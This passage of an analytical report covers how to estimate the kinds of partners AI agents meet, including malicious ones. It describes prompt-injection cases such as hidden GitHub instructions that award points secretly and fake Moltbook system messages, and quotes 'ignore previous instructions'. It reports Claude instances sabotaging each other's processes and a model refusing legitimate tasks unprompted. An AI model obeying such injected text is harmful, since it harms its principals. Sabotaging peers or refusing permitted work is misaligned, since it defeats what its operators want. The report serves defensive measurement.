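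Activity is also very uneven among the accounts that post. Zerhoudi and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 0.779 for posts, where 0 means every account posts the same amount and 1 means one account writes everything. One account studied in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) wrote 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes.

Ning Li (2026) found in *The Moltbook Illusion* that four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, or 32% of those in the sample, almost all on 5 February. When several of them commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests a shared script. However, the 32% depends on the size of the sample. Li's had about 450,000 comments over two weeks, while Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 6.7 million over 40 days, including 2.2 million on a single day in early February. The same 131,399 comments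 would be 2% of the larger collection, although it may also contain more comments by these four accounts.

Most comments also don't lead to a two-sided exchange. Eziz (2026) found in *Fast Response or Silence* that most comments in Moltbook's first week never received a direct reply. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91% of post authors never returned to their own threads, and that only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. An evaluator who cares about negotiation or cooperation should count only the exchanges in which both sides took part. For an evaluator who cares about what an agent reads, comment counts miss some encounters, because an agent can read a post without leaving a trace. Those posts could include any of the 9,247 that *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) identifies as attempts to hijack their readers.

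### How far people steer the accounts

Every Moltbook agent has a human owner, and one person often owns many agents. The security firm Wiz found that 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts. Owners write the files that set each agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules, as *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes. Moltbook also steers agents through an instruction file that they regularly fetch and follow. When Moltbook redesigned that file around 1 March, the number of daily posts halved.

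Li tried to measure more direct steering from the timing of posts. An agent left alone wakes on a schedule and posts at fairly even intervals, but the intervals become irregular when its owner tells it to post. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's intervals by their mean. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a ratio above 1.0 as human-influenced. The other 29.9% were in between.

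Li validates the method mainly with a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent needed new login credentials. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, which Li explains by saying that regular agents had to wait for their owners to notice the outage. But Li also reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and explains this by saying that regular agents needed no manual work and came back before the human operators. This contradicts the first explanation. Irregular posting can also have other causes, such as an unreliable server or an agent that posts only when it finds something relevant, and Li found no association between timing and either the content of posts or the type of owner.

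Even if the timing method worked perfectly, 54.8% would not be the share of partners who are people, because an agent that posts on its owner's command still writes the post. Such a partner is an AI agent with an attentive owner. The partner is a person only when someone writes the text and posts it through an agent's account, which Moltbook's early security flaws made easy. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns of such imitation, but nobody seems to have measured how common it is.

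### Counting partners by activity

An agent meets active partners more often than idle ones, so an estimate of the partner mix has to weight each account by its number of encounters. Suppose 900 AI agents have one encounter each and 100 scripted bots have 81 each. The bots account for 8,100 of the 9,000 encounters, or 90%, but a count of registrations would put them at 10%.

In general, if there are N_k accounts of type k with an average of a_k encounters each, then

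p_k = N_k × a_k / Σ_j N_j × a_j

Accounts that registered and never did anything have no encounters, so they drop out.

The Moltbook timing data show how much weights can change the estimated mix. Among accounts that Li could place clearly in one class, 22% were regular posters and 78% were irregular. Regular accounts made a median of 11.3 posts a day and irregular ones 5.0. Weighting by those rates raises the regular accounts' share to about 39%. This estimate is rough because the formula needs means and Li gives medians.

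As with shops, sampling encounters is better than sampling accounts. In the example with 1,000 agents, a random sample of 50 accounts would usually include between 1 and 9 of the busy ones. Even with correct weights, the estimate of their share of encounters could be anywhere from 62% to 95%. A random sample of 50 encounters would usually give an estimate between 82% and 98% without weighting.

The a_k in the formula should count only encounters with accounts outside the partner's own group, so the grouping has to come before the weighting. The lnpay wallets, for example, made 23% of all x402 payments on Base but never paid an outside seller. A plain activity count would make them nearly a quarter of the payers that a seller can expect.

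### Checks to run before using a count

In the latest count of x402 payments, Jin and colleagues found 11.64 million on Base in the 30 days to early August 2026, worth $639,049 in total, from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers. They describe this as an active market of frequent, low-value purchases. This count, like any similar one, needs five checks before it is used to estimate a partner mix.

1. Ask what one record stands for. Here it is a payment, averaging 5.5 cents, for something the ledger doesn't describe. The seller may be a fixed-price data feed or an AI agent, so the count can't be divided into partner types until someone samples the sellers and contacts them.
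2. Work out what a fake record costs and who gains from it. A count deserves more trust if each record costs its creator real money, or if nobody ranks or rewards services by the total.
3. Compare it with a second count. Xiong and colleagues found 50,985 ERC-8004 identities on Base in May, and Jin and colleagues found only 40,591 in August. The public interface that Jin and colleagues used probably leaves some out, and a gap of 20% is a fair warning about the precision of any one source.
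4. Group the accounts, remove what stays inside a group and report the unresolved part as a range. Jin and colleagues didn't group the wallets. If the shares from Ling and colleagues' study still held, about 1.7 million of the 11.64 million payments would have gone to someone outside the payer's group. Those shares change whenever a large operator starts or stops, so the analyst has to calculate them again for each period.
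5. Plot the count by day and look for jumps. Jin and colleagues' total works out at 388,000 payments a day. On 9 June, according to Ling and colleagues, a single pair of wallets began trading and raised the daily count by about 395,000. If that pair was still running in July at the same rate, it could account for practically the whole market.

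## From market shares to the chance of meeting a copy or a rival

Payment ledgers, agent registries and most traffic records don't show which model an agent runs on. Without labelled logs, an analyst can estimate the shares of copies and rivals among agent partners only by combining how widely each model is used with an assumption about which agents meet.

### If agents met at random

If a model runs a share s of the agents active in some setting and agents meet at random, then a share s of its agent partners are copies and the other 1 − s are rivals. The analyst has to weight s by encounters, as with marketplace accounts. Because s covers only agent partners, the analyst multiplies it by the agents' share of all partners to find how often the model meets a copy. In the invented table of shop visits, AI agents made up 6.7% of the partners that buyers' agents met, so with s = 0.4, copies would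 be 2.7% of all partners.

The chance that two randomly chosen agents share a model is the sum of the squared shares, Σ s_i². In HUMAN's October traffic data, used here only as an example, Meta has 59% of agent requests, OpenAI 30% and everyone else 11%. The two large shares contribute 0.348 + 0.090 = 0.438. A single model with the remaining 11% would add 0.012, and many small ones would add almost nothing, so the chance is 0.44 to 0.45.

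That figure is an average that doesn't apply to any single agent in the example. If agents met at random, copies would make up 59% of a Muse agent's agent partners and 30% of an OpenAI agent's.

Even the 30% figure holds only if each operator runs a single model. Rijo splits OpenAI's share among ChatGPT Agent (15.9%), the Codex browser (8.8%) and the Codex Chrome extension (5.2%). If those three products run on different models, the sum of squares falls to between 0.38 and 0.40, and ChatGPT Agent meets copies 16% of the time.

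Economists use the same sum, called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure market concentration. They usually compute it from percentages, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing a published index by 10,000 gives the chance that two random agents match. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten users who put factual questions to competing models and gradually shifted toward those that had answered correctly. When Qwen3 entered, the index rose from 1,941 to 2,430, so the chance of a match rose from 19% to 24%. Over the same period, DeepSeek V3.2's share fell from 21% to 11.6%, so its chance of meeting a copy nearly halved.

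The simulation also gives a reason not to estimate market shares from quality. Qwen3 had the best benchmark score and would have received 29% of queries if they had been divided in proportion to scores. It received 36% when it entered late and 58% when it was there from the start, with the same seven models in the market in both cases.

### When buyers' agents meet only sellers' agents

The assumption that agents meet at random fails badly in a market with two sides. A shopping agent deals with sellers' agents, so the models other shopping agents run don't affect its chance of meeting a copy. If b_i is model i's share of buyers' agents and t_i its share of sellers' agents, both weighted by encounters, then a buyer's agent on model i meets a copy with probability t_i, and a random buyer's agent and seller's agent run the same model with probability Σ b_i × t_i.

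Here are the October shares on the buyers' side with invented ones for the sellers:

| Developer | Buyers' agents | Sellers' agents | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 59% | 5% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Others | 11% | 45% | 0–5% |

The total is 18% to 23%, about half of the 44% to 45% expected under random meeting. The difference is far larger for a single agent such as Muse, which would meet copies in 5% of its encounters with sellers' agents, compared with 59% under random meeting. Agent A from the opening section, which beats agent B only if copies make up more than half of its partners, would win at 59% but lose at 5%.

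Pooling both sides into one market doesn't fix this. If every buyer's agent ran on one model and every seller's agent on another, the pooled shares would be 50% each and the formula would predict a match half the time, when the true rate is zero. The analyst needs separate shares for sellers and can get them from the sample of visited shops described earlier.

### Assortment

In other settings agents meet their own kind more often than chance would give. This tendency is called assortment, and the simplest formula for it is

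P(copy) = r + (1 − r) × s

A fraction r of encounters are with copies regardless of market shares, and the rest are random draws from the market. With a market share of s = 0.3 and r = 0.2, the chance of meeting a copy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, almost 50% higher than the market share.

The formula assumes that every model has the same r. If only this model has an r above zero, agents of all the other models meet at random. Copies then take up some of its agents' encounters, so it supplies only 0.24 of the 0.94 left for random meeting, or 26%. Its agents' chance of meeting a copy falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.26, or about 0.40.

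Assortment can arise when one firm deploys the same model on both sides of a deal. Anthropic did this on purpose in the two runs of its office marketplace where every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, which makes r equal to 1. A company whose purchasing agents deal with its own subsidiaries' sales agents could do it by accident if it has one contract with one developer. Assortment can also come from a platform's default. If a marketplace offers a built-in assistant to both buyers and sellers and most of them accept it, the platform's model will be on both sides of most deals, however small its share elsewhere.

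Agents that meet in software projects seem to come from the same product far more often than chance would predict. In Russo's GitHub data, 98.4% of the pairs of overlapping requests came from the same product. Even if random pairing matched products half the time, r would be (0.984 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.97. This is an upper estimate for copies, because the data don't identify models or owners.

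Firms that use only one developer also create assortment among their own agents, but fewer firms now use only one. Kharazian's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) found that 16% of American businesses in the payment firm Ramp's data paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year before. That share must have risen a good deal since. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that 43.8% of businesses paid Anthropic in August and 39.8% paid OpenAI, while Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that only 55.9% paid for any AI product in September. The first two shares add up to 83.6%, so at least about 28% of businesses, or about half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both.

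### Sub-agents

An agent's sub-agents are usually copies of it, so it meets copies by design. Suppose 70% of an agent's exchanges are with its own sub-agents, 10% of the rest are with outside agents, and a share s = 0.4 of those outside agents are copies. Copies then account for 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.4 = 71.2% of its exchanges. Without the sub-agent exchanges, the figure is 4%.

The 4% figure is the right one for any result that depends on a partner with its own interests, such as the price an agent gets or how often someone cheats it. Sub-agents belong in the estimate, on a separate line, only when the evaluator scores the whole team's work, such as how well an agent and its helpers build a program together.

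Two agents with the same owner aren't necessarily on the same side. Anthropic distinguishes agents that call each other like tools, with a defined input and output, from agents that meet as peers with their own goals. In one experiment, it asked three instances of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. The agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that kept killing the others' processes. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 most ended by force or never settled. A firm could easily create such a conflict by mistake, and those encounters should count even though one firm owns all three agents. The count should exclude exchanges in which both sides work for the same principal toward the same goal.

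### Which published share to start from

No published figure gives s weighted by encounters. Companies publish shares of users, sessions, spending, tokens and downloads, and the choice among them matters a great deal. These are the figures for OpenAI:

| Measure | OpenAI | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions on six chatbots | 81% | September 2026 |
| Large companies' spending on models | about 56% | around the end of 2025 |
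| Monthly users of AI assistants | 46.4% | end of May 2026 |
| US businesses that pay it | 39.8% | August 2026 |
| Agent requests to websites | 30% | October 2026 |
| Companies' use of models in production | 25% | mid-2025 |

Applying the random-meeting formula to these numbers gives an estimate that an agent on an OpenAI model meets copies in between a quarter and four-fifths of its encounters with other agents.

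凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower that give ChatGPT more than 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million. The published shares match those counts, so a person who uses two assistants appears twice, and someone who opens ChatGPT once a month counts as much as someone who uses it all day. Session counts reflect how often people use each assistant. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports 61 billion ChatGPT sessions in September. Together, the two sources imply that ChatGPT's users open it about five times as often as other assistants' users open theirs, though the months and the lists of services differ.

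Both measures describe people talking to chatbots, and in most of those sessions no agent deals with anyone else. Meta's assistant had under 5% of users in May, yet Muse sent 59% of agent requests in October. Google's Gemini had 27.7% of users, but agents from all companies other than Meta and OpenAI sent a combined total of only 11% of the requests HUMAN saw.

Business figures have different faults. Ramp's data counts any payment in a month as adoption, so one subscription counts the same as a million-dollar contract, and the rates overlap because a business can pay several providers. Surveys of spending and of usage disagree about which provider is first. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* puts OpenAI at about 56% of large companies' spending. Menlo Ventures (2025), which said it measured use in production rather than spending, put Anthropic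 first with 32%, ahead of OpenAI with 25% and Google with 20%. Each firm's survey favours a company it has invested in (OpenAI for a16z, Anthropic for Menlo Ventures), although the difference between spending and usage may be enough to explain the gap.

Both surveys are also old for a market growing this fast. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the firm's latest report on companies' AI use, puts spending on AI deployment at $177 billion, more than four times the whole market a year earlier. The firm's 2025 shares therefore predate more than three-quarters of that spending.

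Encounters can also surge while spending barely rises. Kharazian (2026) found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that businesses' AI spending rose 1.65% in October. Agent requests on HUMAN's network rose 2.6-fold that month, largely because of a consumer product that hardly appears in business accounts.

Token counts (a token is a word or piece of a word) mostly come from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models. The investor Tunguz calculates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, produced 69.1% of the tokens there that he could classify. OpenRouter's customers are unusual, however, since Ramp found that only 6.4% of businesses that spend on AI use such routing platforms. Free promotions also distort the counts, and Dataconomy mentions some that raised the token volume of MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model. Cheap models also have a larger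 share of tokens than of spending, because, as Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) points out, tokens from expensive model developers cost 10 to 30 times more.

A model's share of spending can be very different from its share of tokens or encounters. In an invented example, customers spend $60 on model A at $5 per million tokens and $40 on model B at 50 cents per million, so A processes 12 million tokens and B processes 80 million. A's agents use 100,000 tokens per encounter because they write code between messages, while B's use 20,000, so A has 120 encounters and B has 4,000. Model A therefore has 60% of the spending, 13% of the tokens and 3% of the encounters.

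Download counts are the weakest guide to how often agents will meet a given model. BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models passed 1 billion downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by January 2026. But one downloaded file can be used in millions of encounters or none, and automated systems may download the same file every time they start.

Data on requests to websites come closest to what the formula requires, since each request at least involves an agent and an outside party. But these data count pages instead of partners and cover only the visiting side. They also go out of date quickly. HUMAN Security (2026) found that in June, Perplexity's Comet made up 47.6% of agent traffic, Claude 20.8%, OpenAI's Atlas 16.5%, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent 7%. Over the next four months, the sum of squared operator shares rose from about 0.33 to at least 0.44.

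### One model in many products, and many set-ups of one model

Market shares are usually given by brand, but two brands can run on the same model. Two shopping assistants that differ only in the software around that model are copies. Suppose four products have 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of encounters, and the two smaller ones share a model. The chance that two random agents match is then 0.34, rather than the 0.26 calculated from brand shares, and an agent of either smaller brand meets copies 40% of the time instead of 20%.

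Fine-tuned models, which developers make by training an existing model further, are harder to classify. BestHub counts more than 200,000 models derived from Qwen. Two of them may differ slightly in tone or behave quite differently, depending on the extra training. It seems best to count them with the rivals under a separate label, as with Claude Haiku and Claude Opus earlier.

Conversely, copies can differ in how their owners have set them up. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had agents sell identical goods in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, which in theory drives prices down to cost. Agents that set a new price each round and saw the raw record of their rival's prices could keep prices well above cost against agents with the same set-up. Agents that received a summary of past results and revised their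 pricing plan only every 25 rounds moved toward cost. In some markets that mixed set-ups, one agent held a high price while the other kept undercutting it, and both still sold above cost.

Willis and colleagues had found large effects from instructions such as "selfish". Bichler and colleagues' result extends this to choices that look purely technical, such as how much history the agent sees. An agent tested against copies with its own set-up may therefore get very different results when it meets copies that strangers have set up. Set-ups are probably similar within one firm but not in an open market.

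### Whether rivals behave like copies

The split between copies and rivals matters only if the agent's results against them differ. Copies do act much alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same moment and asked them to build a game, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a pricing game, three to eight Claude agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic expects agents in deployment to vary more, partly because they won't all be Claude.

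A study from October 2026 casts doubt on how much variety other developers' models would add. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents review code, screen job applicants and referee scientific papers over five rounds. Each agent gave a numerical score, saw the discussion so far and scored again. In most teams, the spread of scores fell by at least half, and the average drifted toward one end of the scale, moving less and less in later rounds.

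The same problems persisted when they mixed models from different developers, for example by having one write the code and another review it. In the coding task, teams produced up to 50% fewer security flaws overall, but certain flaws grew more common from round to round in code that the reviewers considered ready to use. Several of these flaws, such as links that can redirect a user to an attacker's site, appeared across model families. A reviewer from another developer may therefore miss them nearly as often as a copy would.

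This doesn't establish that rivals act like copies in general. All the models came from Qwen, DeepSeek, Nvidia and Moonshot, so the study provides no direct evidence about mixing Claude with GPT or Gemini. The agents also worked as a team toward a shared answer, while agents negotiating against each other have a reason to diverge.

Results differ in games with more at stake between the players. In Huynh and colleagues' experiment, a single Qwen player made most groups of Gemini Flash-Lite players fail. Results fall somewhere in between for Hanabi, a card game in which players see their teammates' cards but not their own and help one another by giving hints. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports average scores of 14.9 for teams of Grok 3 Mini and 11.3 for teams of o4-mini. Teams with one Grok and one to four o4-minis scored between the two, though the evidence is preliminary. Older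 game-playing agents trained by trial and error tend to do much worse with unfamiliar partners than with their own kind.

People may differ from agents in ways that blur the split further. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had people and agents negotiate in a conquest game where no deal was binding. Agents accepted 67.6% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 56.3% for people, and were much more reliable about keeping their deals. An analyst who can't separate copies from rivals can at least separate both from people.

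A small test can show whether the estimate needs to separate copies from rivals. The evaluator runs the agent against copies, then against the most likely rivals, and compares the average results. If the two averages differ by 0.1 points, even a 40-percentage-point error in the share of copies shifts the overall score by only 0.04 points, so the evaluator can combine the two classes.

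## Estimating the share of malicious partners

An analyst can estimate the shares of people, copies, rivals and scripts by labelling a sample and correcting for labelling errors. This works badly for malicious partners because they are rare. Suppose 0.1% of an agent's partners are malicious, and a detector has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99. More than nine in ten of its flags are false, so the correction depends on knowing the specificity almost exactly. An analyst who estimates it at 0.991 gets a share of 0.21%, about twice the true figure, and one who estimates it at 0.989 gets a share slightly below zero.

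Attackers also distort the count. They hide, sometimes by posing as well-known agents. They choose whom to attack, so the rate one agent encounters can be a poor predictor of the rate another will encounter. An extra attempt takes them almost no money or effort, so a single operator can supply most of the encounters.

Pogorelec reports that Cequence blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at one consumer brand in 31 days. About 82% of that traffic scored too low to set off conventional bot detection, so a firm relying on that detection alone would have counted only about 630,000 attempts. Pogorelec gives no total for logins, so the malicious share can't be calculated from these figures. Attackers would have made 26% of all attempts if the brand had 10 million genuine logins that month, and 3.4% if it had 100 million.

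### When a sample contains no attacks

If a share p of encounters are malicious, the chance that n randomly sampled encounters include no attack is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that would still produce a clean sample one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If there are no attacks in n random encounters, the share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

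Zero attacks in 1,000 encounters is therefore still consistent with a share of 0.3%, which would mean 30 attacks a day for an agent with 10,000 daily encounters. Ruling out a share above 0.01% takes 30,000 encounters without an attack. The agent in the opening section, which breaks even at a share of 1.3%, needs only about 230 to show that the share is probably below that level. If the sample contains one attack, the upper limit on the share rises to about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

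The rule assumes that the labeller recognises every attack. If it catches only a fraction Se of them, the limit becomes 3/(n × Se). For a detector that catches 18% of attacks, as the conventional one did at the consumer brand, the limit is 1.7% after 1,000 encounters with no detected attacks.

A search that finds no attacks may be too small to show that attacks are rare. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched GitHub for hidden text that tries to steer AI agents. They found attacks in the README files, or front pages, of 4 of the two million most-starred projects, which is 2 per million. They found none in 250,000 READMEs from newly created projects and took this as support for the view that attackers don't operate in obscure new projects. But finding none in 250,000 is consistent with a rate of up to 12 per million, six times the rate among popular projects.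 If the rate were the same 2 per million, a sample of that size would still contain no attacks about 60% of the time.

Checking flagged and unflagged records separately, as described earlier, helps in estimating the share of malicious partners. Suppose an agent has 100,000 encounters and a simple detector flags 500 of them. Staff check all 500 and find 40 attacks, then check a random 3,000 of the other 99,500 and find none. By the rule of three, at most about 0.1% of the unflagged encounters are attacks, or about 100. The total is therefore between 40 and about 140, a share of 0.04% to 0.14%. A plain random sample of 3,500 encounters would probably have included only one or two of the 40 attacks.

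People have to do this checking, at least for now. Nakibly and Babo reviewed 1,019 items that a language model had labelled as attacks and confirmed 32. They also found 11 attacks that the model had put in another category.

### Estimating the attacks that every detector missed

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by tagging the animals they catch, then seeing how many in a second catch have tags. Security staff can use the same method, called capture–recapture, with two detectors. If the first finds n₁ attacks, the second finds n₂, and m attacks appear on both lists, the estimated total is

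N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the first detector finds 60 attacks and the second finds 40, including 24 that the first also found. The second detector therefore caught 24 of the first one's 60, or 40%. If it catches 40% of all attacks, the 40 it found imply a total of 100. Together the detectors found 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 different attacks, so by this estimate both missed the other 24.

Because the two detectors caught so few attacks in common, chance can change the estimate considerably. An overlap of 30 would have given a total of 80, and an overlap of 18 would have given 133. The method also requires a record of which detector caught each attack, not just each detector's total. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), which studies two inspectors looking for defects, points out that knowing how many defects both found should make the estimate more precise.

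The formula assumes that each attack is equally likely to be caught, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains. This assumption fails when some attacks are hard for any detector to recognise. Suppose there are really 200 attacks and neither detector can recognise 100 of them. The detectors still find 60 and 40 with 24 in common, so the estimate is still 100.

One attack in Nakibly and Babo's collection shows how this could happen. A small game project has a coding agent that carries out users' feature requests. One user requested a new command. Hidden text in the request asked for the command to award the requester a million points and for this to be kept secret during review. The request contained no phrase such as "ignore previous instructions", so two detectors that search for such phrases would both miss it, however different their lists of phrases.

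The estimate can also be too high. If one detector specialises in fake logins and the other in hijacking text, they will rarely find the same attack, and the small overlap will inflate the estimate. The best pair would use different evidence to find the same kinds of attack.

### What decoys can count

A honeypot is a decoy system set up only to attract attackers and record what they do. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (*OllamaDrama*, 2026) ran four honeypots that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own server. Over the 84 days up to 20 September 2026, the honeypots recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 network addresses.

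Nobody has an ordinary reason to contact a decoy, so it collects attacks efficiently. But its records can't show what share of partners are malicious, because they leave out the ordinary ones.

Not all of the visitors were necessarily attackers, either. In about 79% of the interactions, the visitor only asked which software version or models the server had, as services such as Shodan, which catalogue machines on the internet, routinely do. Elzer and colleagues warn against automatically treating general traffic to an internet-facing server as malicious. Attempts to add, delete or alter models, which are much harder to explain as innocent, made up 1.4% of the interactions.

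The counts also depend heavily on whether the unit is interactions or addresses. Two of the decoys gave fixed replies and two gave more lifelike ones. The simple pair drew 2.3 times as many interactions as the lifelike pair, but almost the same number of addresses (1,799 and 1,859). A single address sent 63,690 requests to one decoy, more than a fifth of the overall total.

The two pairs must have had 865 addresses in common (1,799 + 1,859 − 2,793), so capture–recapture gives an estimate of about 3,900 addresses in all, about 1,100 more than the decoys recorded. The true number is probably higher, because scanners that contact every server they can find make the overlap larger than independent visits would.

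Decoys can also supply a background rate. These four averaged about 870 interactions each per day. If a real server had the same background and 100,000 genuine requests a day, 0.9% of its requests would come from such visitors. However, the two decoys in a commercial cloud received 3.3 times as many interactions as the two on a university network, so the rate depends on the decoy's location. Unlike a decoy, a real shop also has money and customers to steal from. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Say Shibboleth* that some attacking agents can recognise decoys and avoid them. For both reasons, a decoy's background rate is probably too low for a shop.

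Decoys are more useful for recording attacks that an analyst can replay against a detector to measure its sensitivity. The measured sensitivity will still be too high if attackers save their best methods for real targets.

### How much hostile text agents could read

Three large studies measured hostile text in sources that agents read, and each study's headline figure is far larger than its count of attacks on agents.

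In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs classified 228,684 Moltbook posts from late January to mid-February 2026 and found that 18.28% were harmful. Most of these were manipulative or insulting posts, such as appeals to fear. Only 3,378 posts, or 1.48% of the total, were explicitly malicious, such as those that tried to steal passwords or get readers to run harmful commands.

The 1.48% may be too low for a partner mix. Two accounts, probably run by one person, posted 7,179 times on 31 January, including 4,999 times in a single minute. Of those posts, 1,884 contained a fake system message telling readers to upvote and follow. These were probably not among the 3,378 posts that make up the 1.48%, because the largest group of similar posts in that set had only about 207 members. They count as malicious under the definition used here because they were attempts to hijack readers, and including them raises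 the share to 2.3%. The campaign would add very little to a share measured by accounts, since it involved only 2 of about 39,500.

Nakibly and Babo examined 142.7 million GitHub issues (reports and requests that users file with a project), pull requests and comments. They looked for instructions to AI in hidden comments, which agents receive but the website doesn't display. Of the 2,281 instructions they found, most were notes from projects to their own agents, and only 43 were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. Six of the 43 sent data to services that security researchers favour. Nakibly and Babo counted these as attacks because a victim can't tell the difference. Under the rule that testers who intend no harm are not malicious, some of the six might have to be excluded.

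In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) studied the wider web by searching 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of hijacking attempts. They confirmed such text on 9,676 pages, or 8 per million. Nakibly and Babo give a rate of about 13 per million, which comes from dividing all 15,387 instances by the number of pages in the archive. That overstates the share of pages affected, because some instances came from targeted searches of other sources and one page can hold several.

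The figure of 8 per million is too low in that a search for known phrases misses attacks with other wording, but it also includes text that many site owners use for defence. Thousands of instances told AI systems not to reuse content or tested whether a visitor was a machine, while 13 tried to extract secrets. More than half tried to disrupt the visitor, typically by telling it to output random numbers. That is an attempt to hijack the visitor, even if the owner only wants to stop scrapers, so an analyst has to decide whether it counts as malicious before using the total.

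| Place | Count | Out of | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub issues, pull requests and comments | 43 attacks | 142.7 million items | 0.3 |
| Web pages | 9,676 pages with hijacking text, including defences | 1.2 billion pages | 8 |
| Moltbook | 3,378 malicious posts | 228,684 posts | 14,800 |

Nakibly and Babo also cite a study that found hidden instructions in about 1% of résumés, or 10,000 per million. A high rate is not surprising, because job applicants write the whole document and gain directly if the screening agent obeys. An agent that screens applicants should encounter hidden instructions at more than a thousand times the rate of an agent reading random web pages.

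These figures don't measure the share of malicious partners an agent will meet, because agents don't read at random. The 9,676 web pages came from only 285 of the 24.8 million sites in the archive. Most agents will never visit any of these sites, but an agent that works on one may encounter hijacking text repeatedly.

The trend seems to be upward, but few figures are available. Google reported in April 2026 that malicious hijacking text in Common Crawl had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so the increase could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600.

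In November, the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes or paraphrases the agency as saying that attackers were combining hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. This suggests that attempts have become cheaper, so each attacker can make more. But the attacks targeted organisations in general, not specifically their agents. The report is a good reason to raise the upper end of an estimated range for late 2026, but it doesn't show by how much.

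### Attackers choose their targets

An average over all of GitHub hides large differences between projects. Of the 43 attacks, 19 targeted projects run by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. At least 24 addressed a specific agent that the project runs, such as one that sorts new issues, and 9 named that agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attackers must have read the project's set-up.

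Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, received four of the 43 attacks. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and the fourth attack, on 19 August 2026, was number 28,901. So at least one in about 7,200 items had been an attack, more than 400 times the average rate across GitHub. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it uses a project known to have been attacked several times, but chance alone would almost never put four of the 43 attacks in one project.

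Besides stratifying by type of work, as for other partners, the analyst should therefore stratify by what an attacker could gain: whether the agent can spend money, which passwords or keys it holds, and how well known it is. In a sample of 281,627 agent visits that Cequence examined in October, about one in seven involved booking, buying, signing in or managing an account. An attacker has much more to gain from those visits than from the rest, in which agents mostly read pages or compared products.

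### Share of encounters and share of losses

Suppose an agent has 10,000 encounters. In 9,990 of them, ordinary mistakes such as missed discounts cost its principal $2,000 in total. The other 10 are with attackers, two of whom succeed and take $2,000 each. Attackers make up 0.1% of the encounters and cause 67% of the losses. If the attackers make 990 more attempts that all fail, their share of encounters rises to 9%, but the losses stay the same.

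For this reason, it is better to estimate losses from attacks in three parts:

expected loss per encounter = share of malicious partners × chance that an attack succeeds × loss when it does

The first part comes from logs, the second from tests, and the third from records such as refunds and fraud claims. Published studies mostly cover the first part. For example, 10a Labs measured how often agents could have met malicious posts, but not whether any agent obeyed them.

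Nakibly and Babo did test the second part, by replaying the 43 attacks against five models, each playing the role of the targeted agent with simulated tools. Four models never carried out the hidden instruction. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, carried out all or part of it in 8 of the 43 cases (19%). Two agents that read the same issues could therefore meet the same share of malicious partners but suffer very different losses.

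Attacks can do harm even when they fail. Claude Opus 5.5 never obeyed the hidden text, but it returned no answer in 22 of the 43 cases, leaving the legitimate task undone. It still refused in 6 cases after the researchers removed the hidden text, so the attack accounts for only some of the refusals.

### A share that reacts to the agent

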